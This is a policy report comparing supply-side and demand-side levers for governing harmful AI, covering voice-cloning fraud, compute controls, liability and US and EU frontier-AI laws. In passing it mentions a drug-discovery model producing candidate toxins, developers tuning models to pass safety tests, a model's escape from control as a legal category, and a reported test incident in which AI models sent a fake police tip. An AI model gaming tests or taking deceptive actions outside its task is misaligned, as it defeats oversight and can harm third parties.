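# Demand-side and supply-side levers for governing harmful AI capabilities

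## What supply-side and demand-side levers act on

Governments can reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Supply-side levers restrict the organisations that make specialised chips, own data centres or train models. Demand-side levers act on the people and businesses that want, buy and use AI. The terms come from economics, and drug policy uses the same division. *Drug demand reduction*, an entry by DPNSEE, a network of drug-policy groups in south-east Europe, describes demand reduction as prevention, treatment and rehabilitation, and supply reduction as the use of law enforcement to limit production and distribution. The network regards the two as complements.

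Supply and demand are harder to tell apart in AI because most of the companies involved buy from one business and sell to another. Tracing a single harm from the chip to the victim helps distinguish them.

### One scam, seven stages

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, divides the AI industry into seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data, trains models and sells finished products.

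A voice-cloning scam draws on most of these roles. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance. The caller said a relative was in hospital and urgently needed money. The man sent 95,990 rupees in under an hour, then contacted the real acquaintance, who had never called. The FBI's annual report first gave separate figures for AI-related scams in its 2025 edition, which recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Emergency calls like the one in Kolkata cost Americans more than $5 million of that, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, which puts the real toll of AI-enabled fraud far higher than the reported one.

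**Chip makers.** Nvidia holds 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that leading factories use. Each is a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that restricting them restricts everyone downstream. A regulator can ban exports, require owners of large computing clusters to report them, or require monitoring hardware on chips, if engineers can make that work. These measures would not have helped in Kolkata, because cloning a voice takes little compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models). Limits on chips also restrict medical research as much as they restrict fraud.

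The **cloud providers** Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent compute to most developers. They already measure how much each customer uses because they bill by use, and they can cut a customer off at once. A regulator can order them to screen customers by checking who they are and what they intend to do before granting access. American proposals would make providers notify the government about foreign customers who use more than a threshold amount of computing power, but a voice-cloning scammer would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

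**Data suppliers** collect the recordings, text and images from which models learn. Illinois requires companies to get opt-in consent before collecting biometric data, and the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete whole models after egregious misuse of data. These measures can protect people whose voices go into a training set, but they do much less for a person whose voice a scammer copies, because the scammer supplies that recording.

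**Developers** are organisations that train AI models. Regulators can require safety reports, tests before release and hidden marks that identify output as synthetic. Legislators can make developers liable for harm. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or to follow its own safety framework. Curl and Rozenshtein see two difficulties with testing: "safe enough" is hard to define, and developers may tune a model to pass the required tests without making it safer.

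**Deployers.** A deployer uses someone else's model in a product, service or internal process. In this scam, the deployer would be a company selling a voice-cloning product. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed products from six companies and found that four lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised voice cloning. A regulator has far more options here than at the chip stage. It can require proof that the speaker agreed, require incident reports, or ban a particular use. An injured person can also sue over a badly designed product.

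**Enabling platforms.** The scammer still has to reach the victim and collect the money. Curl and Rozenshtein use banking rules on identity checks and suspicious transactions as a model for regulating online marketplaces, sites for hiring casual workers and social networks. Many of these businesses are intermediaries between maker and user, like payment companies, app stores, web hosts and search engines. The transfer of money is often the easiest step to stop. Seth reports that by the end of June 2026, India's system for reporting financial fraud had helped save more than 111 billion rupees across over 3.28 million complaints. Legislators can also make an intermediary bear part of the loss. US law lets card-holders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, and *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites that rule as a reason financial institutions invest in security.

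**End users.** Fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, so prosecutors can charge the Kolkata caller under existing law, but anonymous accounts and foreign servers make suspects hard to find. Where existing law leaves a gap, legislatures can create a specific offence, as many have done for sexual deepfakes. Organisations are also end users. If a bank relies on AI, a regulator can require it to train its staff, keep logs and have a person approve high-stakes decisions.

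The victim is not part of any of the seven stages. Seth advises readers to hang up on such a call and ring the person back on a saved number, which would have stopped this fraud without acting on any company in the chain.

### Sorting the levers

Supply-side levers, such as a cap on chip sales, limit the AI capabilities that companies make or release, or the inputs they need to make them. Demand-side levers, such as prosecuting a scammer, act on those who want, buy or use a capability, by deterring, persuading, treating or punishing them or by setting terms for their purchases. Government purchasing is also a demand-side lever, because companies compete to meet the standards that agencies publish for the products they buy.

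Supply and demand levers are harder to separate in the middle of the chain, where a deployer is both a buyer and a seller. A legislature could require the voice-cloning company to check a model's safety record before licensing it, which works through demand because it sets terms for a purchase. The same statute could require the company to block cloning without consent, which works through supply because it limits what the company may release. Both levers can also work through intermediaries, since a payment company can refuse to serve the seller of a harmful tool or flag the people who buy it.

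Export controls are also mixed, but for a different reason. The legal duty falls on the supplier, but the government imposes it to keep a chip from a particular buyer, and other customers may still buy the same chip. Export controls are supply-side levers by the definitions above because they limit an input, but their success still depends on how badly the excluded buyer wants the chip and where else that buyer can get one. Customer screening at a cloud provider works the same way for individual accounts.

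### Position, timing and defence

Supply-side levers usually act upstream, meaning nearer to the chips than to the victim, and people often treat the two terms as synonyms. But supply-side levers can also act downstream, and demand-side levers can act further upstream. Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots restricts supply at the fifth stage, well downstream, while a government that writes safety tests into its contracts with developers uses a demand-side lever to change conduct at the fourth. A lever's position mostly affects its precision. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that upstream measures are blunter because upstream companies know little about how anyone will use the product, and the same capacity can produce a phishing email or ordinary marketing copy. Upstream measures suit harms that a regulator can recognise without context. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of child sexual abuse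 material (CSAM), which is harmful whatever the circumstances.

Both supply-side and demand-side levers can act before or after a harm. On the supply side, developers can face tests before release and a lawsuit after an accident. On the demand side, a warning campaign comes before the harm and a prison sentence after it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that penalties look like a late intervention, but their crucial effect comes earlier, on people who are still deciding whether to act. Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar point about lawsuits, which compensate victims and also give companies a reason to prevent further harm.

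The distinction between supply-side and demand-side levers can also be confused with the choice between weakening attackers and strengthening defenders. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defenders where possible. They borrow the technologist Vitalik Buterin's image of armouring the sheep instead of defanging the wolves. Supply-side and demand-side levers against misuse both act on attackers. Supply-side levers take away their tools, and demand-side levers reduce how many of them want to attack. A bank that holds a suspicious transfer for a day does neither, because the scam fails even though the scammer is just as willing and well equipped. Any comparison of the two levers should therefore treat defence as a separate category.

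### A simple model of expected harm

The differences are easier to see in a formula:

*expected harm = number of would-be misusers × share who obtain the capability × share of those who succeed × damage per success*

Risk analysts already multiply factors in this way. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage from each success. They also quote a shorter formula from other researchers, which multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. This report's formula leaves out repeat attempts and treats access as a separate factor, because most supply-side levers change access.

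Demand-side levers mainly reduce the first factor, by dissuading or deterring people from trying. Supply-side levers mainly reduce the second. The third and fourth correspond to what Bernardi and colleagues call defence and remedy. For example, calling back on a saved number lowers the share of scams that succeed, and a bank that recovers the money lowers the damage from those that do. Some measures affect more than one factor. A deployer that records who cloned which voice makes misuse riskier for the user and may drive some users away from the product.

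Suppose 1,000 people want to run a voice-cloning scam, 40 per cent of them can get a suitable tool, half of those succeed, and each success does one unit of damage.

| Case | Would-be misusers | Obtain the capability | Succeed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| A quarter of the people dissuaded | 750 | 40% | 50% | 150 |
| Access halved | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 100 |
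| Both | 750 | 20% | 50% | 75 |

Halving access reduces harm more in this example only because it is a larger cut than dissuading a quarter of the people. The factors multiply, so a given percentage cut in any one of them cuts harm by the same percentage, and dissuading half the people would also bring the total to 100. The choice between levers therefore depends on how large a cut each can achieve in practice and with what drawbacks. Because the factors multiply, the levers also overlap. Separately they remove 50 and 100 units of harm, but together they remove only 125, since some of the people dissuaded would never have got the tool anyway. The formula also omits everyone who clones a voice for a good reason, such as narrating an audiobook. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses hinders some good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

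Terms from economics and criminology describe how these factors respond to a policy. *Price elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10 per cent price rise cuts purchases by about 5 per cent, so a restriction that works only by raising the price would remove few buyers.

*Displacement* is when sellers or users move to another source, product or place after enforcement. If half of the 200 people who lost access in the example find another supplier, access rises to 30 per cent and harm to 150, which is no better than dissuading a quarter of them.

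*Deterrence* means discouraging someone from an act through the threat of punishment. Its effect depends on how likely and how severe the punishment is, and Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on the criminologist Daniel Nagin, hold that likelihood matters far more than severity.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that a developer cannot undo such a release, even if severe harms follow. This limits how far any later measure can lower the access factor.

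The worked example treats all misusers as alike, which is a serious weakness. If the 250 people who gave up were half-hearted and would have succeeded one time in ten instead of one in two, they accounted for only 10 of the original 200 units of harm. Dissuading them would leave 190 units instead of 150. Supply-side levers have the same problem. If the 200 people who lost access were equally unlikely to succeed, harm would fall to 180 units instead of 100.

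Real attackers do differ this much. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a five-step scale of attackers that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of capable state institutions. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor dominated the added risk. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The nine experts they consulted about one of the scenarios disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. The disagreement still means that the number of would-be misusers, which demand-side levers are meant to reduce, is among the hardest factors to measure.

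## The case for restricting developers and computing power

The case for supply-side levers starts from the fact that it is fairly easy to list the companies that could build a powerful AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of organisations working at the frontier of AI in the tens, which is few enough for a regulator to inspect. By contrast, nobody knows how many people would misuse such a model, and a regulator cannot watch everyone who uses a chatbot.

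Some harms also cannot be undone. No court could compensate for a pandemic the way a bank refunds a fraud victim. Sastry and colleagues think restrictions in advance are justified when the harm would be so large that those responsible could not pay for it afterwards.

Upstream restrictions can also cover misuses that nobody has foreseen, because a limit on who can train or obtain a model applies regardless of how that person intends to use it. A law against voice-cloning fraud does not cover misuses that legislators have yet to imagine, and developers cannot foresee them all either. Anderljung and Hazell warn that even careful assessments before release will miss some misuses, especially for large general models.

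Finally, measures that act only on the use of AI will miss some cases. Running one copy of a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so a regulator has little hope of finding every copy. Thieves could steal a model, and criminals and hostile states fear legal penalties less than companies do. A single use may also cause disproportionate harm. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen for one person, who then shares the design widely. They add that a model could do damage while its developer is using it only in-house, where rules about sales to the public would not apply.

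The claim that there are few suppliers is the one most likely to weaken over time. Few organisations can build the most advanced models, but many more can usually match a given model a few years later.

### The misuse chain and the misuse-use trade-off

These premises support restricting some capabilities but don't show which ones. Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to choose in a 2023 preprint, which became a journal article in 2025 with von Knebel as a third author. They divide misuse into a chain of three stages: someone obtains the AI capability and whatever else the misuse requires, the misuse harms people, and society responds. With sexual deepfakes, a developer could stop its model from producing the images, a social network could detect and remove them, and a court could punish the person who made them.

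Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act at later stages where that works, because upstream measures are blunter. A developer often cannot tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or from someone paid to test its security, while an investigator looking at an actual break-in usually can.

Their misuse-use trade-off compares the harm that a restriction prevents with the benefit that it destroys:

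*harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = value ratio × targetedness ratio*

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm that the restriction removes divided by the share of the benefit that it removes. (The preprint's formula defines the ratio this way, but one sentence in the text inverts it.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside what it costs to run.

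Suppose a model produces 1,000 units of benefit and 100 units of harm, so the value ratio is 0.1. A ban eliminates all the benefit and all the harm, so its targetedness ratio is 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.1, which means society gives up ten units of benefit for every unit of harm prevented. A filter that stops 80 per cent of the harm and 4 per cent of the benefit has a targetedness ratio of 20. The product is then 2, because the filter prevents 80 units of harm and loses 40 units of benefit.

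Real filters may be much less accurate. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI classifier that caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written text. If a misuse filter were no more accurate, and affected everything it flagged equally, it would cause more than three times the losses it prevented in this example.

In Anderljung and Hazell's summary of the argument, restrictions on capabilities are most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold:

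- The harm from misuse is especially large.
- Measures at the later stages do not work well enough alone.
- The restriction can target misuse without blocking much legitimate use.

### A worked case: toxin design

In 2021 two researchers tested whether an AI model for discovering drugs could propose poisons instead. It generated more than 40,000 candidate toxins in a few hours on a 2015 laptop, and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons such as the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the model with public data and software.

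Anderljung and Hazell argue that this case meets all three conditions. A chemical attack could kill many people. Later measures are weak because an attacker can choose almost any target and punishment comes after the deaths. Targeted restrictions also exist. A developer could keep the model on its own servers, block any compound above a set level of predicted toxicity, and approve exceptions for scientists working on antidotes. It could also log who requested what, which would help police before or after an attack.

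Supporters of the restriction concede that a determined group could train its own model, so the restriction would reduce the number of capable attackers without eliminating them. They also concede that controls outside AI probably matter even more, such as requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders, because a predicted toxin cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

This experiment used a laptop, so no limit on data-centre chips would have prevented it. The case supports controls on access to models and chemicals but not controls on compute.

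Targeted phishing, in which a fraudster tricks one victim with a personalised message, is much less suited to restriction, because a model that refused to write such messages would also refuse a lot of ordinary marketing work. For phishing, Anderljung and Hazell put more weight on flagging suspicious users and helping recipients detect the messages.

### Why compute is easier to govern than other inputs

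Developers need computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people to train a model. Sastry and colleagues rate how easily a government could govern each of these inputs. They rate computing power high on every property they consider, and they rate no other input high on any of them.

Large amounts of computing power are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The largest data centres need permits, a grid connection and up to several billion dollars. Satellite images reveal most of these buildings but not what runs inside them, and most large data centres are used mainly for computing other than AI. A government would still need reports from the owners to find out what each data centre runs.

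Compute is also **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy a published one. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Computing power is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. This lets legislators write a threshold into law as a number of operations. A research team's talent has no comparable unit.

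The last property is the **concentrated supply chain**, with its near-monopolies in chip design, fabrication and lithography. Sastry and colleagues compare it with the nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only one. New suppliers also take a long time to appear, as the most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

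These properties would let a government see who is training large models, steer compute towards beneficial projects and cut off developers who break the rules. The authors differ in how many of these measures they would support. Their case is strongest for training, because running a finished model takes much less hardware. It also depends on enforcement, and buyers have already tried to smuggle chips past American export controls.

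### Chips as uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), builds a wider security policy on the same foundation. They expect rival states to deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. Terrorists are less predictable, so the paper recommends that governments limit what terrorists can do instead of trying to influence what they intend. This approach, which the paper calls nonproliferation after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has three parts.

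The goal for chips is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, and inspectors would check that chips stayed where their owners had declared them. Chips could also measure their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to tell whether they were in the right country, and shut down if moved.

Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights (a model's trained parameters) to be secure against terrorists and rogue employees. They do not propose trying to keep out the major powers, because that could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, because nobody could recall the weights once they were released.

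For models that the public can use, they recommend filters, identity checks and mandatory government tests of safeguards. Verified virologists could get access that anonymous users would not. They prefer liability to licensing for getting developers to improve their safeguards, because best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

Hendrycks and colleagues support the focus on chips by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence about general models, but the toxin experiment shows that a narrow model can be dangerous with very little compute. A terrorist group is also more likely to use somebody else's model than to train a frontier model itself, so protecting weights and checking users probably matter more against terrorists than licensing chips does.

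### What the law requires of developers

Laws can require developers to disclose what they are doing, or they can limit what developers may build and release. American states have mostly required disclosure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the others. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes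 or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger.

SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and it sets no limit on a model's capabilities. The law does more than require disclosure, because it makes a developer's published promises enforceable. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

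New York's legislature came closer to a real limit in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, is much closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act still differs from California's in places and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules.

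Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. An audit makes it harder for a company to misreport what it does, but the auditor does not decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

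The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Providers of such models must also test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's original timetable gave the European Commission enforcement powers from August 2026, including the power to demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

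| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Most duties start 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, annual outside audit | None |
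| EU AI Act | Model duties in force since August 2025 | Documentation for all general-purpose models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest | No fixed ceiling, but the Commission can demand withdrawal |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, argues that transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The US Congress may go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models, which would directly limit supply, but the same draft bill would override state AI laws.

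### Objections and replies

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj, who helped advise the US government on chip export controls, argues that AI chips are not comparable to uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can track uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless uses, so controlling them tightly means monitoring the people who use them. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to catch only the dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

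Sastry and colleagues accept much of this and add that inspectors cannot detect chips by their radiation. A more serious mismatch, they point out, is that a nuclear bomb design is of little use without the material, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training. They reply that nuclear controls show only that governments can track a scarce and dangerous input for decades, and that chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear goods. That seems a fair defence of monitoring large training runs, but it does not show that controlling chips would contain a model once its weights were public.

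**Upstream restrictions also block legitimate uses.** A rule that stops a model from writing about violence also stops it from helping a crime novelist, and academics who lose access to a model can no longer look for its faults. Supporters reply that restrictions can be narrow. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and small projects, and they estimate that only about 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips. In early 2024, renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million, far more than any university laboratory could afford. This reply works better for rules about training than for filters on finished models, which can still block the novelist's work.

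**Control over compute concentrates power.** thedavidsj fears that whoever ran a severe global regime could use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, which might be worse than the catastrophe the regime was meant to prevent. Sastry and colleagues also worry that companies could capture the regulator and that spies would want its records of who is training what. To limit abuse, they propose legal limits on what a regulator may demand, with judicial review, public reports and protection for whistleblowers.

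The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because thedavidsj accepts some export controls and customer checks. Such safeguards are plausible for a regulator that oversees a few dozen companies, but much less reassuring for a regime that must monitor every sizeable computer in the world. Curl and Rozenshtein also note that spreading AI among more companies can make enforcement harder.

**Compute thresholds become outdated as training gets cheaper.** Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. A model as dangerous as today's frontier could therefore fall below 10²⁶ operations in a few years. Some models already need far fewer operations. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³. Meanwhile, rising budgets push more models above the threshold. *Illinois Imposes Transparency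 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026.

Regular revision can help keep compute thresholds current. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature acknowledged in the bill that models behind the frontier may one day need their own law. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute as long as more compute yields better results, so a threshold that rises with the frontier can still cover them.

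But a rising threshold gives up control of older capabilities, including any that are dangerous in absolute terms. To keep control of those, the regulator has to lower the threshold as training gets cheaper, which extends the restriction to smaller companies, then universities, and eventually individuals. Each step makes the restriction less targeted and gives the regulator more power. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute controls may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does. Hendrycks and colleagues also see nonproliferation as a way to gain time, which governments could use to protect critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

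## The case for governing uses and strengthening defences

Restrictions on chips and developers may only delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Two other approaches address capabilities that have already spread. One regulates how people use AI and punishes misuse, and the other makes likely targets harder to harm.

Capabilities have spread quickly in the past. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 used.

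### Regulating the application

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the online school DeepLearning.AI, wants governments to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. His 2023 testimony, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, compares AI to the electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate weapons and medical devices, not motors. Ng would likewise apply medical rules to software that diagnoses patients but would not regulate the underlying model according to its size. He would ask for more transparency from companies with many users, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100.

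The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, takes a similar view. Perault (2025) points out in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that no single law governs how companies build computers, yet a person who commits a crime with one is still liable.

In the AEI article *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) focuses on what developers can control. A carmaker has to make a car safe to drive, but it does not have to foresee that someone will use one to carry a bomb into a market. Howell argues that if developers had to answer for every later use of a model, they would never let it out of their control, and open release would end.

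### Harm before anyone buys the product

Ng counts a system still being tested in a company's data centre as technology, because no customer can use it yet. Several incidents in 2026 happened at that stage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Anthropic disclosed its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the European Commission is looking into reports of test incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that involved outside organisations. A rule that applied only to finished products would not have covered these incidents.

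The toxin experiment needed only a laptop, which supports Ng's point that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. But governing only uses would leave out the controls on access that Anderljung and Hazell proposed in response.

### What the law already forbids

Supporters of use-based regulation often say that the worst uses of AI are already illegal. The industry group NetChoice, for example, cites the laws on wire fraud and identity theft. The claim is largely right, and some people who want to regulate developers agree with it. A 2025 proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, accepts that identity fraud and the distribution of CSAM are already crimes, and calls for new rules for large frontier developers to deal with other risks.

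Enforcing these laws is much harder. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a prosecutor must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt and a private plaintiff must prove who caused the harm. Neither can start until someone identifies the offender, which may depend on platforms and foreign authorities with their own priorities. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that user liability works best against intentional misuse by people the law can find and deter. Evidence from CSAM can help show how far punishment deters even those people.

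This problem affects demand-side levers more than supply-side ones. A government can inspect a developer in its own territory wherever the eventual victims and offenders are, but it needs another government's help to punish a fraudster overseas.

### Do rules about uses spare good uses?

In *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, Ng praises the US Federal Trade Commission for targeting fake reviews and not the makers of models that can write them. He doubts that a model could tell an honest customer who wants help with a review from a spammer. The commission can look at what the person did with the text, so its rule can be narrower than any filter on the model.

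Other rules about uses have been less precise, and they face their own version of the misuse-use trade-off because they can also deter legitimate uses. Hawaii and California restricted deceptive AI-generated election material, but federal judges blocked both laws because they could also have discouraged parody and satire. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that vague penalties could stop journalists from probing models for bias and small businesses from automating useful work.

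Rules on uses can also cover far more companies. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a newsletter article, highlights the argument that regulating by use sounds friendly to business but often has a much broader scope. California's SB 53 applies to a handful of frontier developers, while Colorado's 2024 AI Act, aimed at discrimination, would require risk-management programmes and impact assessments for systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, whatever the size of the model. Lawmakers postponed the Colorado act until at least June 2026.

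Sector-specific rules can also leave gaps. A chatbot that answers both medical and insurance questions might come under two regulators or neither. Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation* argues that sector regulators will miss part of the problem because a general model can be misused in so many fields, and it proposes a central regulator instead. This objection is weak for an ordinary crime such as fraud, since criminal law already applies across sectors, but it is stronger for a general model that can help with many kinds of attack.

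### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulations. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent also ruled out letting the government shield AI companies from liability. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, agrees with Bessent that existing liability law works better than new rules.

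In theory, a developer that expects to pay for damage will try to prevent it. The government then does not have to know which precautions work best, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months.

Unlike punishment for misusers, however, developer liability acts on supply, because it gives companies a reason to release less or add safeguards. That is why many people who favour use-based regulation oppose it. In a letter that opens *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place*, an issue of his newsletter The Batch, Ng criticised lobbying for "unreasonable types of liability on model trainers if others misuse their models".

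Howell's comparison with cars helps show where developer liability makes sense. A developer loses control of an open-weight model when it releases it, much as a carmaker loses control of a car when it sells it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still see requests and close accounts, so it is fairer to hold it responsible for misuse it could have noticed. Curl and Rozenshtein would put responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Deployers would be responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures, and users for sophisticated misuse that deployers could not reasonably have anticipated.

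Two proposals in Congress set different standards for developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the expected damage from a model from $10 million to $4 million. If a court considers the safeguard reasonable, both a reasonable-care standard and Trahan's standard give the developer a strong reason to buy it. Victims bear the remaining $4 million under reasonable care, while the developer bears it under Trahan's standard. Trahan's standard also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, or to withhold a model whose benefits it cannot fully charge for.

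Existing law may not fit every case. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc adds that the law is unclear on whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays.

Liability also works better when some regulation supports it. A plaintiff has to show what the developer did and what a careful developer would have done. Published safety frameworks and incident reports can help show both, but companies have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. The White House seems to have run into this problem. On 9 October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. That demand is close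 to the reporting duty state laws already impose.

Even a well-designed liability system makes victims wait for compensation. Curl and Rozenshtein note that developers pay the initial cost of complying with preventive rules, while under liability the victims suffer first and then have to sue. Lawsuits are a poor remedy for small and widespread losses, because someone who has lost $200 will rarely hire a lawyer, even if a million other people have lost the same amount.

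The European Union has taken the opposite approach, with detailed rules for developers but no dedicated AI liability law. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and some members of the European Parliament now say the withdrawal has left gaps.

### Adaptation buffers

The second approach assumes that some attackers will get the capability and that the law will not stop all of them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued for it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in April 2025. She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, but disagrees that the answer is to keep such models from them indefinitely.

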